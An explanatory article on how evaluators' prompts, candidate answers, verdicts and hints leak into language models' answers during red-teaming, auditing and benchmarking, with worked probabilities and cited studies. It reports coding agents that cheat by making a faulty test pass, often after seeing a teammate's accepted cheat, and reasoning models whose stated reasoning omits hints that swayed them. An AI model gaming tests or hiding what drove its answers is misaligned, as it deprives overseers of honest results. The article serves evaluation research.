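# How Evaluator Feedback Leaks into a Model's Answers During Red-Teaming and Probing

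## What a probing session consists of and what feedback can spoil

Red-teaming, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to learn how it fails. The US standards agency NIST defines it, in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and it reached AI through cybersecurity. Red-teaming a language model is mostly conversation. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a workshop summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how testers learn what the model should not do and then prompt it repeatedly, using different strategies to get the unwanted behaviour. Probing is a broader term for any questioning that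 aims to find out what a model knows, does or tends to do.

A benchmark, by contrast, puts the same list of questions to every model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write from experience at Microsoft that benchmarking and red teaming are different jobs, because a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already described. A red team can adapt to the system in front of it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as red teaming's key advantage. Adapting means reacting to what the model has just said, and those reactions give the model information.

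### Roles and inputs

The target is the model under test. The questioner, a person or an AI agent, writes the prompts and replies to the target's answers. The judge, also either a person or a model, scores those answers. In a small manual session, one person is often both questioner and judge. Automated tools tend to separate the two roles. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model, called the auditor, to simulate scenarios for the target and another to score the transcripts. Anthropic has run it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

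An automated questioner can do more than send messages. According to Anthropic's published diagram of Petri, its questioner can also set the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), create fictional tools, simulate their results, roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and write the opening words of the target's reply.

All of this reaches the target in the same way. During a conversation the model's weights, the numbers that training set, stay fixed. The model builds an answer one word fragment at a time, and the probability of each fragment depends on the text before it. In an ordinary chat the software supplies the whole conversation so far each time it asks for a new answer. In symbols, the answer in round *t* is a draw from

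$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, q_1, a_1, q_2, a_2, \ldots, q_t),$$

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the system message, each *q* for a message from the questioner and each *a* for an earlier answer. If the questioner rejects the first answer, the rejection is part of $q_2$ and therefore part of the input to every answer from then on. Markers separate the user's text from the model's, but both kinds condition what comes next.

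The earlier answers need not be the target's own, because a conversation's history is text that anyone can write. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), every target continues a session that began in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although none of the targets is a Claude model. A target might detect that it didn't write the earlier answers and behave differently as a result, but the experiment did not measure this.

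Leakage is a change in the target's answers, or in the reported result, caused by what the evaluator supplied during probing. Every prompt affects the answer to some degree, but this becomes a problem when an evaluator credits the model with content that came from the prompts.

### An invented session

In the fictional exchange below, a questioner suspects that a document-summarising model has a hidden behaviour, meaning a habit it acquired in training and does not disclose. Bracketed numbers mark where the questioner passes information to the model.

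The questioner begins: "Your training gave you an unusual habit when you summarise documents. What is it?" The target's input now includes the statement that a habit exists and that it concerns summaries (1). The target replies that it knows of no such habit and tries to be accurate. The questioner then offers three candidates, that is, possible answers for the target to consider: the model leaves out dates, or it favours the first person a document quotes, or it softens criticism of companies (2). The target picks the dates, and explains that short summaries often lose them. "No, that isn't it," the questioner writes (3). The target tries the first person quoted. "Not that either" (4). "So do you soften criticism of companies?" (5)

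"Yes," the target answers. "When a document criticises a company, I tend to choose milder words than the source does. I should have mentioned this at the start."

The model's last reply paraphrases, in milder words, the third candidate, which the questioner had already written. Replies (3) and (4) are verdicts, the questioner's rulings on whether an answer is right or wrong, and after the second verdict only one candidate remained. A program that could only cross items off a list would have reached the same answer. Because the reply is specific and a little contrite, a reader who saw only the last exchange might take it for a confession.

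The harm depends on what the questioner knew. In a training exercise, the questioner may have planted the habit. Both rejections were then true and the final "yes" is correct, though it doesn't show that the model knew the answer. A questioner with only a hunch would have rejected the same two candidates because they didn't fit the hunch. The "yes" could then be false, even though the two transcripts would be identical.

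A model's testimony about itself would be weak evidence even without the leading questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour, using questions that described each situation only abstractly. The correlation was +0.04 for direct self-report and at best +0.22, when the model had to choose between two situations. Asking about AI assistants in general gave +0.16, which suggests that much of the small signal was not specific to the model being asked. On average, the models also understated their harmful behaviour. So an initial denial is weak evidence of innocence, but a later switch to "yes" hardly makes the testimony more reliable. The questioner in the invented session did not look at any summaries, but could have given the target some documents that criticise companies and some that criticise charities, and compared how it summarised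 them.

### What the session could be evidence for

An evaluator might draw any of three conclusions from a session like this one: that the model can produce some output or behaviour X, that it produces X at a certain rate, or that X was in the model before anyone mentioned it. The first two correspond roughly to capability and propensity, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach language to apes, defines as the ability to perform an act and the tendency to attempt it. Tests often blur the two, a problem raised in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), and some rely on "what would you do" questions with no real situation behind them. The third conclusion is about where X came from, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

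**The model can produce X.** Leakage does little harm to this claim. If a questioner coaxes a model into writing working malware over ten rounds, the coaxing doesn't change the fact that the malware works. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies how strongly a success supports the claim. Let ε be the probability that the procedure reports a success when the model is incapable of X. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, so an ε of 0.01 gives a factor of 100. When X is rare, a run without a success barely changes the odds.

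The exception is copying. If a questioner pastes in most of the program and asks for the last few lines, ε rises, because a model that could never have written the malware might still complete it. Otherwise the claim holds, as long as it says only that the model can produce X in this conversation, after these prompts. If the aim is just to show that a model can produce harmful content, it is sensible to end a red-team exercise as soon as such content appears, although *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises for ending there.

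**The model produces X at a certain rate.** The questioner's choices directly affect this number. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the harm is elicited, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the rate for the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reach a similar view of the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, whose definition must include what information the attacker has and how repeated tries are combined into one result. They say comparisons between AI systems often make the same mistake as comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

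Feedback can produce just such a mismatch. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, had GPT-4o question six models and comment on their wrong answers, with instructions to guide them towards their mistakes without giving the solution. On problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, the score of GPT-4o as the target rose from 0.444 at the first attempt to 0.566 at the second and 0.636 at the third. The order of the models changed as well:

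| Target model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7b | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.552 |

Qwen is better than Llama at mathematics on the first attempt, but worse once there has been any feedback. Kim and colleagues label the rounds and present the gain as an ability to revise, which is fair to measure. Reporting only the third column as "accuracy" would count the interviewer's help as the model's own ability.

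The questioner's background knowledge can matter too, even if the target never sees it directly. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding tasks with four pairings of auditor and target, keeping the targets' weights the same. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, scores for reward hacking, here the use of unintended workarounds on impossible tasks, rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of the same rise, so a description of what to look for was the main help. A sample codebase lowered the scores, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing. The experiment found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, which is a reason not to assume that every rate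 changes this easily.

If an expert sends a hundred probes and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because the probes are not independent. The four answers in the invented session therefore count as a single observation.

Leakage can destroy the evidence that **X was in the model before anyone mentioned it**. Kaur measures the weight of a result by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. For the summarising model, the result is the final "yes", and the hypotheses are that the model did or did not have the habit before the session. To illustrate, suppose this style of questioning gets a "yes" from 90% of models that have the habit and 10% of models that lack it. The ratio is 9, and an evaluator who began with a 10% belief in the habit should now be at 50%. Suppose instead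 that models without the habit say "yes" 85% of the time, because two rejections and a leading question are enough to produce that answer. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the evaluator's belief should rise only from 10% to 10.5%. If the two percentages were equal, it should not change at all. The confidence of the reply would add evidence only if models with the habit sounded more confident than models without it.

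A red-teamer hunting for any failure and an auditor making a diagnosis therefore need different standards. The red-teamer may hint, flatter, reject and insist, as long as the failure recurs when someone replays the prompts and the prompts did not already contain it. An auditor who reports that a model has a hidden habit is telling its developers that there is something in the weights to find and remove. That claim needs evidence that a model without the habit would have answered differently. For instance, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) counts a confession only if the prompt was unrelated to the behaviour, and under that rule the summarising model made no confessions.

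In practice, people mix the two jobs. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, so they can easily use a transcript from a hunt as evidence for a diagnosis.

### Leakage and contaminated training data

Evaluators already worry about contamination, where answers reach a model through test questions in its training data. Contamination happens before the session starts and alters the model's weights, so it persists in every conversation, including a fresh context, which is a new conversation containing nothing from earlier rounds. Leakage during probing is in the text of the conversation, so a fresh context removes it, although the questioner may repeat the same hints.

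The two problems have different remedies. An evaluator can guard against contamination by writing new questions or altering old ones, as Kim and colleagues did before their interviews. All six models scored lower on the altered MATH problems at the first attempt than under conventional scoring (GPT-4o fell from 0.553 to 0.444), partly because the interviewer marked the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their scores rose once the interviewer began giving feedback. Even when a question is new to the model, an evaluator's hints can give away the answer. Feedback can also cause contamination if a developer later trains a model on the transcripts of probing sessions.

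The evaluator's input can affect the result in four ways. Candidates give the model an answer to repeat or accept. Verdicts rule answers out or steer the model towards the one the evaluator has in mind. History keeps the candidates, the verdicts and the model's own replies in the input, so a remark in the second round still affects the tenth. Retries with selection affect the report as well as the conversation, because the evaluator tries again after each failure and readers see only the attempt that finally ended in "yes".

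## What showing a candidate does to the answer

A candidate can change a target's answer before the questioner has called anything right or wrong. In the invented session with the summarising model, the three possible habits became part of the input as soon as the questioner listed them. For a candidate *c* and a question *q*, the size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta(c) = p_\theta(c \mid q \text{ with } c) - p_\theta(c \mid q \text{ without } c).$$

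Suppose a target reports softening criticism in 60% of conversations where the questioner suggests it, and in 2% of conversations where the questioner only asks about its summaries in general. The suggestion accounts for 58 of those 60 percentage points. A questioner who brings up this candidate at the start of every conversation never measures the 2% rate.

Showing a model a candidate answer makes the candidate's wording more likely to appear in the reply, because words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again and language models reproduce this regularity. A candidate also shows what kind of answer the questioner wants. After "do you leave out dates?", a reply about tone would not answer the question. If the candidate is a finished piece of work, such as a summary with softened criticism, the model can also continue the pattern.

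Questions differ in how much of the answer they already contain. For the summarising model, they might run from weak to strong like this:

| Form | What the questioner sends | What the answer can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Describe how you write a summary." | The task |
| Named topic | "How do you treat criticism of companies?" | The subject of the habit |
| Named hypothesis | "Do you soften criticism of companies?" | The whole claim, which needs only a "yes" |
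| Worked examples | Two summaries with softened criticism, then a new document | The claim and a way to carry it out |

Weak forms detect a habit less often, but a detection is stronger evidence that the habit is real. Suppose that 10% of models with the habit mention it in response to an open question, as do 0.5% of models without it. A mention then multiplies the odds that the habit is real by 20. If 90% of models with the habit and 60% of models without it say "yes" to the direct question, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.5. But the open question misses the habit nine times out of ten, so questioners are tempted to move down the table to more direct questions.

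### Open questions

The answer to even an open question can repeat words from the question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations (the numbers that model computes while processing a text) in plain language. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on a guessing game. Each inspected model had learned one of 20 secret words, which it would hint at but never write. The oracle received that model's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me", but none of the model's text, and had to answer a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

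Across 6,000 trials per oracle, the free-text answers were right in 22% to 43% of cases. Almost none of the wrong answers named another word from the list of 20. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and they often took the word from the question. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited total of probability, in which a generic word that fits the question takes probability away from the correct word.

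In this game "secret" is an obvious failure, because it is not among the 20 words. An auditor who asks an oracle about a model's "hidden loyalty" has no such list, so an answer about loyalty might look like a finding. The oracle's stated confidence would not help. One of the four reported 100 out of 100 on essentially every trial. Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In one example, the correct answer "blue" and a wrong answer both had a stated confidence of 100%, but the repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the correct one and 10% for the wrong one. Answers copied from the question usually had lower agreement than correct answers.

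### Naming the topic

Interviews about model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, show how raising a topic can affect a model's answers. There are no known correct answers to compare them with, and the interviewer can hardly avoid mentioning the subject. Eleos AI Research, which studies these questions, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic summarised the findings in the model's system card (2025), its report on pre-release testing.

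The interviewer asked Claude whether it consented to deployment. When the interviewer mentioned AI welfare as a consideration, Claude asked for welfare testing, continuous monitoring, ways to opt out and independent representation. When the prompts were more generic, it asked for transparency for users, safety guarantees and better accuracy. A reader who saw only the welfare interviews would conclude that Claude's main concern about deployment was its own treatment. Claude may still be doing more than repeating the prompt, since people also talk about their sleep when a doctor asks about it. But only the generic prompts show which concerns Claude raises on its own.

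A topic can also determine the answer almost completely. *claude and performative uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a standard question about their experience. After a self-referential prompt, 100% of the answers reported having experiences, compared with 0–2% in the control conditions. The final question was the same in both cases, so publishing only the question and the answer would have left out the prompt that changed the result.

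### Suggesting the answer

When a questioner names the hypothesis, the target can do little except agree or disagree. Language models have a known bias towards agreeing with their users, so a "yes" is weak evidence. Eleos found that Opus 4's statements about consciousness and welfare changed dramatically with context. By default it said it was uncertain, but simple differences in prompting could lead it to claim that it was a person who had been hiding the truth, or to describe itself as mere pattern-matching.

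Eleos repeated the exercise in 2026 with two intermediate versions of Claude Mythos Preview, conducting 259 manual interviews. Its summary, in Anthropic's system card for the model, describes Mythos Preview as "significantly less suggestible than Opus 4" on topics related to AI welfare, but gives no figure for the difference.

Anthropic tested models for suggestibility. Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed each model about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, and the model then rated its feelings about each aspect on a seven-point scale. Some interviewers were told to lead the model in a positive direction and others in a negative one. The test measured the gap between the average ratings in the two sets of interviews, which would be zero for a model that leading questions cannot move. This is a good design because a model's general cheerfulness or gloom does not affect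 its score. Leading interviewers swayed Mythos Preview somewhat, though it usually kept its core position and objected when the bias became obvious. Later Claude models were less susceptible than earlier ones, and the difference was largest in comparison with Opus 4 and 4.1.

A stable answer can still be false. Eleos also found that Mythos Preview's statements about itself closely matched the section on Claude's nature in the constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic trains Claude to have. An answer learned in training can hold up under leading questions without being evidence of an inner state. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. In 83% of Anthropic's automated interviews, Mythos Preview warned that its self-reports might be unreliable because they came from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for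 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

Hint experiments avoid this difficulty by using questions with known answers. The experimenter first records the model's unaided choice on a multiple-choice question and then asks again with a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", each naming a randomly selected option other than the model's first choice. If the model switches to that option, the hint is probably the cause. A model that answers with some randomness will occasionally switch anyway, and a second run without the hint would show how often.

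Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an evaluator might check these steps for signs of a borrowed answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, in which the question came with a hint, which was an earlier answer, a person's answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The models frequently switched to the suggested option, but their chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

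So a model's acknowledgement of a hint is good evidence of leakage, but its failure to mention the hint is only weak evidence against it. If a model leaves out the hint in 70–80% of the cases where it mattered, and always leaves it out where it did not, an omission lowers the odds of leakage by only 20–30%. The rate of acknowledgement also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, reviews a test in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such influences substantially more often than models without a reasoning stage. That test used only one kind of hint, which plays on a model's tendency to agree.

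Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues note that some take the omission as a sign of deception, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's wording can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its answer. Evaluators can measure a candidate's influence directly, without settling this dispute, by comparing the model's answers with and without the candidate.

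### Examples to imitate

A worked example can convey everything a named hypothesis does and also show how to act on it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how examples affect coding agents, which are models that can read and write files and run programs. The study included about 20,000 agents across 17 preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and analysis plans were filed before the data came in.

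Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong value. Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' submitted code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models that were not told the experimental condition confirmed them.

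Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, its agents cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A single example was often enough for other models too:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
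| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat, so the effect of such an example depends heavily on the model.

The effect of showing a candidate also depends on details that may seem unimportant to a questioner. In one comparison, agents imitated a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. When lone agents saw a working cheat as a snippet without an author, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 of 60. So if one handmade example has little effect, other examples could still have more.

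Labelling an example as bad did not undo its effect. In experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for lone agents. A message in the team chat was more effective when nothing had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 cases to 18.

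A questioner who writes "for example, don't tell me that you leave out dates" has the same problem on a small scale, because dates are now in the input. The agents were writing code, not answering questions about themselves, so the percentages don't carry over to interviews.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

When a model does something only after seeing an example, the example may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it something new. Such teaching lasts only for the conversation, in which the model takes a method from its input and applies it. A red-teamer who wants to know what a model can do without help needs to rule out the possibility that the example taught it.

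Vaid considers two explanations for the spread of cheating. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission to do something they already could, or they may learn a new method from it. Four conditions, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, help distinguish between these explanations. The statement in the table told agents that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, but it gave no example of a cheat.

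| | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in the record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat in the record | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The figures come from separate experiments whose conditions are not perfectly matched. The 30 agents that cheated after reading only the statement worked alone, and in the 96% condition the record also labelled the cheat as accepted. But the 44% is hard to explain as teaching, because these agents had seen no cheat and must have worked one out themselves. In another experiment, which also gave agents no cheat to copy, 14% cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed, while none did with an empty record.

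The 64% is more ambiguous. Nobody had approved the cheat, which suggests that the agents learned a method from it, but a teammate's behaviour can also imply permission. Vaid looked for signs of implied permission in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (an explicit statement that cheating is allowed), agents that saw a cheat without labels scored 0.35, and agents that saw it labelled as accepted scored 0.49. The chat warning also suggests that permission mattered, since it left the method visible and still prevented most of the cheating.

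When agents copied an approach, they often wrote that the record showed it was acceptable. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the labels, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a behaviour. He cites the Anthropic study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) for this point. An evaluator should likewise give a target's explanation of why it followed an example less weight than experimental evidence.

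The oracles provide a cleaner test of knowledge, as distinct from behaviour. Torrielli and colleagues also gave them a forced choice by calculating how probable each of the 20 words was as an answer and taking the most probable. The list never entered the oracle's input, so the oracle could not copy from it. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%. In trials where the free-text answer had named none of the 20 words, the forced choice was right 32–48% of the time.

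The list alone cannot account for all of those answers. Without the activations, an oracle's input is the same whichever word is secret, so it could be right in at most one trial in twenty overall. Each word accounts for 300 trials and each oracle had more than 3,400 failures of this kind, so blind guessing could solve no more than about 9% of them. The rest of the correct answers must come from the activations, so the forced choice revealed information that the oracles had but did not include in their free-text answers.

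The test works because the target had the same opportunity to pick each of the 19 wrong words as to pick the right one. If a questioner shows a target only the true candidate and the target agrees, the questioner has nothing to compare that agreement with unless they also try decoys (false candidates that are just as plausible).

Correct details that the questioner did not supply are another sign of revealing. For example, the summarising model might be asked whether it softens criticism of companies and answer that it does, but only for airlines. If its summaries confirm this, the detail about airlines is correct and did not come from the question. New wording alone is much weaker evidence. Every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code, but original code can still follow an idea from the example.

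These tests don't show that a model habitually does what it is able to do. Vaid's agents could evidently write a cheat without seeing one, but lone agents did so 7% of the time, compared with 94% for agents shown an accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem, but mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An auditor who put examples in the prompt and reported 94% as the model's own tendency would be mistaken, because that figure reflects the prompt as much as the model.

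## How much a "right" or "wrong" tells the model

In the invented session, the questioner rejected two candidates and the target then settled on the third. Information theory offers a way to measure how much those two rejections contributed. Its unit, the bit, is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability *p*, the reply carries on average

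$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at one bit when *p* is ½ and falls to zero when the listener already knows what the reply will be. Ten yes/no replies therefore carry at most ten bits, enough to single out one candidate in $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

Choosing among three equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits. The questioner's first "no" left two of the three candidates, which provided $\log_2(3/2)$, or about 0.585 bits. The second "no" left one of the two, which provided one more bit. Together, the two rejections provided all the information needed to make the choice.

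A verdict on a single answer usually provides much less than a bit of information. If a target has 1,024 equally likely candidates and names one, "wrong" removes only that one, which provides 0.0014 bits. A target that learns nothing else needs about 512 tries on average. Ten replies are enough only if each halves the remaining candidates. A questioner can unintentionally come close to this by adding a reason. For example, "No, it has nothing to do with what you leave out" rules out every habit of omission at once.

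The one-bit limit also depends on the questioner using only two replies. If they sometimes write "no" and sometimes "not quite", the replies can also reveal how close the target's answer was. The information is about the answer the questioner has in mind, which may be wrong. A target may also change its answer just because somebody objected, even if the objection carries no information about the truth.

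### Feedback-adjusted chance

On a question with four options, a guesser who knows nothing is right 25% of the time. If an evaluator says "wrong" and allows another try, the chance of success grows, and how fast it grows depends on what the guesser remembers:

| Tries allowed | Never repeats an answer | Avoids only its latest answer | Remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 44% |
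| 3 | 75% | 67% | 58% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% | 68% |

Feedback-adjusted chance is the score that a guesser with no knowledge would reach with the same verdicts and number of tries. The guesser never repeats an answer, because this makes full use of the verdicts. With *k* equally likely options and *t* tries, feedback-adjusted chance is *t*/*k*, capped at 100%.

On four-option questions, chance is 25% on the first try and 75% by the third. A model that scores 40% on its first try is therefore 15 points above chance, while one that reaches 80% by its third try is only 5 points above. In the invented session, there were three candidates and three tries, so chance was 100% and the model could not have beaten it.

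A score clearly above feedback-adjusted chance is evidence that the model has some knowledge of the answer. A score below it doesn't rule this out, because a model with some knowledge can still waste tries by repeating options that the evaluator has rejected.

Bare verdicts help much less with open questions, which have no fixed list of options. If 1,000 habits are equally plausible, ten guesses give a 1% chance of finding the right one. A target that finds it within ten guesses has probably used something besides the verdicts, such as its own knowledge or extra information in the evaluator's replies.

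### "Closer", "further" and hints

Suppose the answer is a number between 1 and 1,024. "Wrong" rules out one number, but "too high" can rule out half of them, so a guesser needs about ten tries instead of 512. "Closer" and "further" can also rule out many numbers the guesser hasn't tried.

*WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) is a benchmark built on this kind of feedback. The player has 100 guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, the player learns the guess's rank by similarity to the secret word, from 1 (the word itself) to 317,756 (the least similar). When the secret word is "teacher", for example, "work" ranks 186th and "employee" 71st. A reply with that many possible values can carry up to 18 bits, more than ten yes/no verdicts combined, although a player without the table of similarities cannot extract all of it.

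The benchmark includes two baselines that show why the choice of chance level matters. One guesses at random and solved none of the 1,500 puzzles. The other is a simple program that solved 39%. It starts with two common words, then averages the positions of its five best-ranked guesses on a map where similar words lie close together, and tries the nearest unused word. All four models beat random guessing but did worse than the program. GPT-4.1 solved 35%, Qwen 3 without reasoning 18%, Llama 4 Maverick 16% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4%.

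The program is a demanding baseline because it uses the same map of words the game uses to calculate ranks. On a smaller set of 50 puzzles, it solved 50%, compared with 62% for the reasoning model o4-mini and 48%, 72% and 100% for three people. McDonald and Emami were measuring how well players search, so the feedback belongs in their test. An evaluator who replies "warmer" and "colder" while looking for a hidden habit gives the target similar help, but may report the result as something the target already knew.

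Hints from someone who knows the answer can give a model even more information. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds to correct wrong answers. In one condition, the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini wrote comments after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with the comments, 26.7 points more than with the verdict alone.

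GPT-4.1 mini had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in full. This stopped the model from copying the final answer, but the comments could still convey much of the reasoning behind it because the filter left the intermediate steps in place.

Newer models also benefit mainly from what the person or model giving the feedback knows. *Seq@K* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks scored against a rubric, a list of marking criteria. Each model attempted 30 tasks several times under each of four conditions. The table gives the share of criteria that failed in the first attempt and passed in the attempt that met the most criteria:

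| Model | Independent attempts | Bare verdicts | Comments from a critic without the rubric | Comments from a critic with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1% | 33.9% | 44.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% | 69.8% |

The repair rate for rubric criteria was 2.1 points lower with bare "right" or "wrong" verdicts than with independent attempts (95% interval −11.5 to +5.8), so there is no sign that the verdicts helped. Critics who knew the rubric roughly doubled the repairs because its contents passed through them into the answers. Comments alone do not explain the increase, since Opus 4.7 did worse with an uninformed critic than with no feedback.

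Some benchmarks give hints on purpose, as Kim and colleagues' interviewer did with mathematics problems. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, used an interviewer model that could see a reference solution and was supposed to give minimal hints. But one hint named the function to call, the dataset and configuration to load, and the file to put the code in. A model that follows such a hint shows that it can carry out instructions, but not that it could have worked out what to do without it.

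With GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, hints raised the average share of requirements that o4-mini met from 50.6% to 58.9%. GPT-4.1 mini's own average fell from 55.0% to 45.6% when it was the model under test, and GPT-3.5's fell from 35.5% to 6.6%, partly because it had trouble rewriting complete solutions. Rontogiannis and colleagues warn that a very specific hint may reveal the solution and a vague one may achieve nothing. They usefully report scores from both before and after the hints.

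### What one verdict does to a score

A verdict can raise a score in two ways: "right" can persuade the target to keep a correct answer, and "wrong" can lead it to repair an incorrect one. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the first answers, *s* the share of right answers that the target keeps, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after one verdict is then

$$A_1 = A_0 s + (1-A_0)r.$$

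Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured all of these quantities in five models, none newer than DeepSeek-R1. They used MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 questions. Each question shows a mathematics problem and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and asks which of four lines of reasoning leads to that answer. After the model chose, an oracle that knew the correct choice told it only whether it was right or wrong and invited it to reconsider.

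Mistral Large was right 75.0% of the time at first. After the verdict, it kept 97.8% of its right answers and corrected 17.1% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 = 0.776, which is the accuracy Tao and colleagues report.

Once an option is out, a blind guess among the other three succeeds 33.3% of the time. Only DeepSeek-R1, with 41.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 37.2%, repaired more than that. GPT-4o was level with the guesser at 33.4%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B (16.8%) managed about half as much. The last column of this table adds a comparison calculated from the first answers. It shows the accuracy of a program that keeps the model's answer after "right" and picks another option at random after "wrong":

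| Model | First answer | Second answer, no verdict | Second answer, after a verdict | Program that guesses after "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.816 | 0.851 |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.886 |

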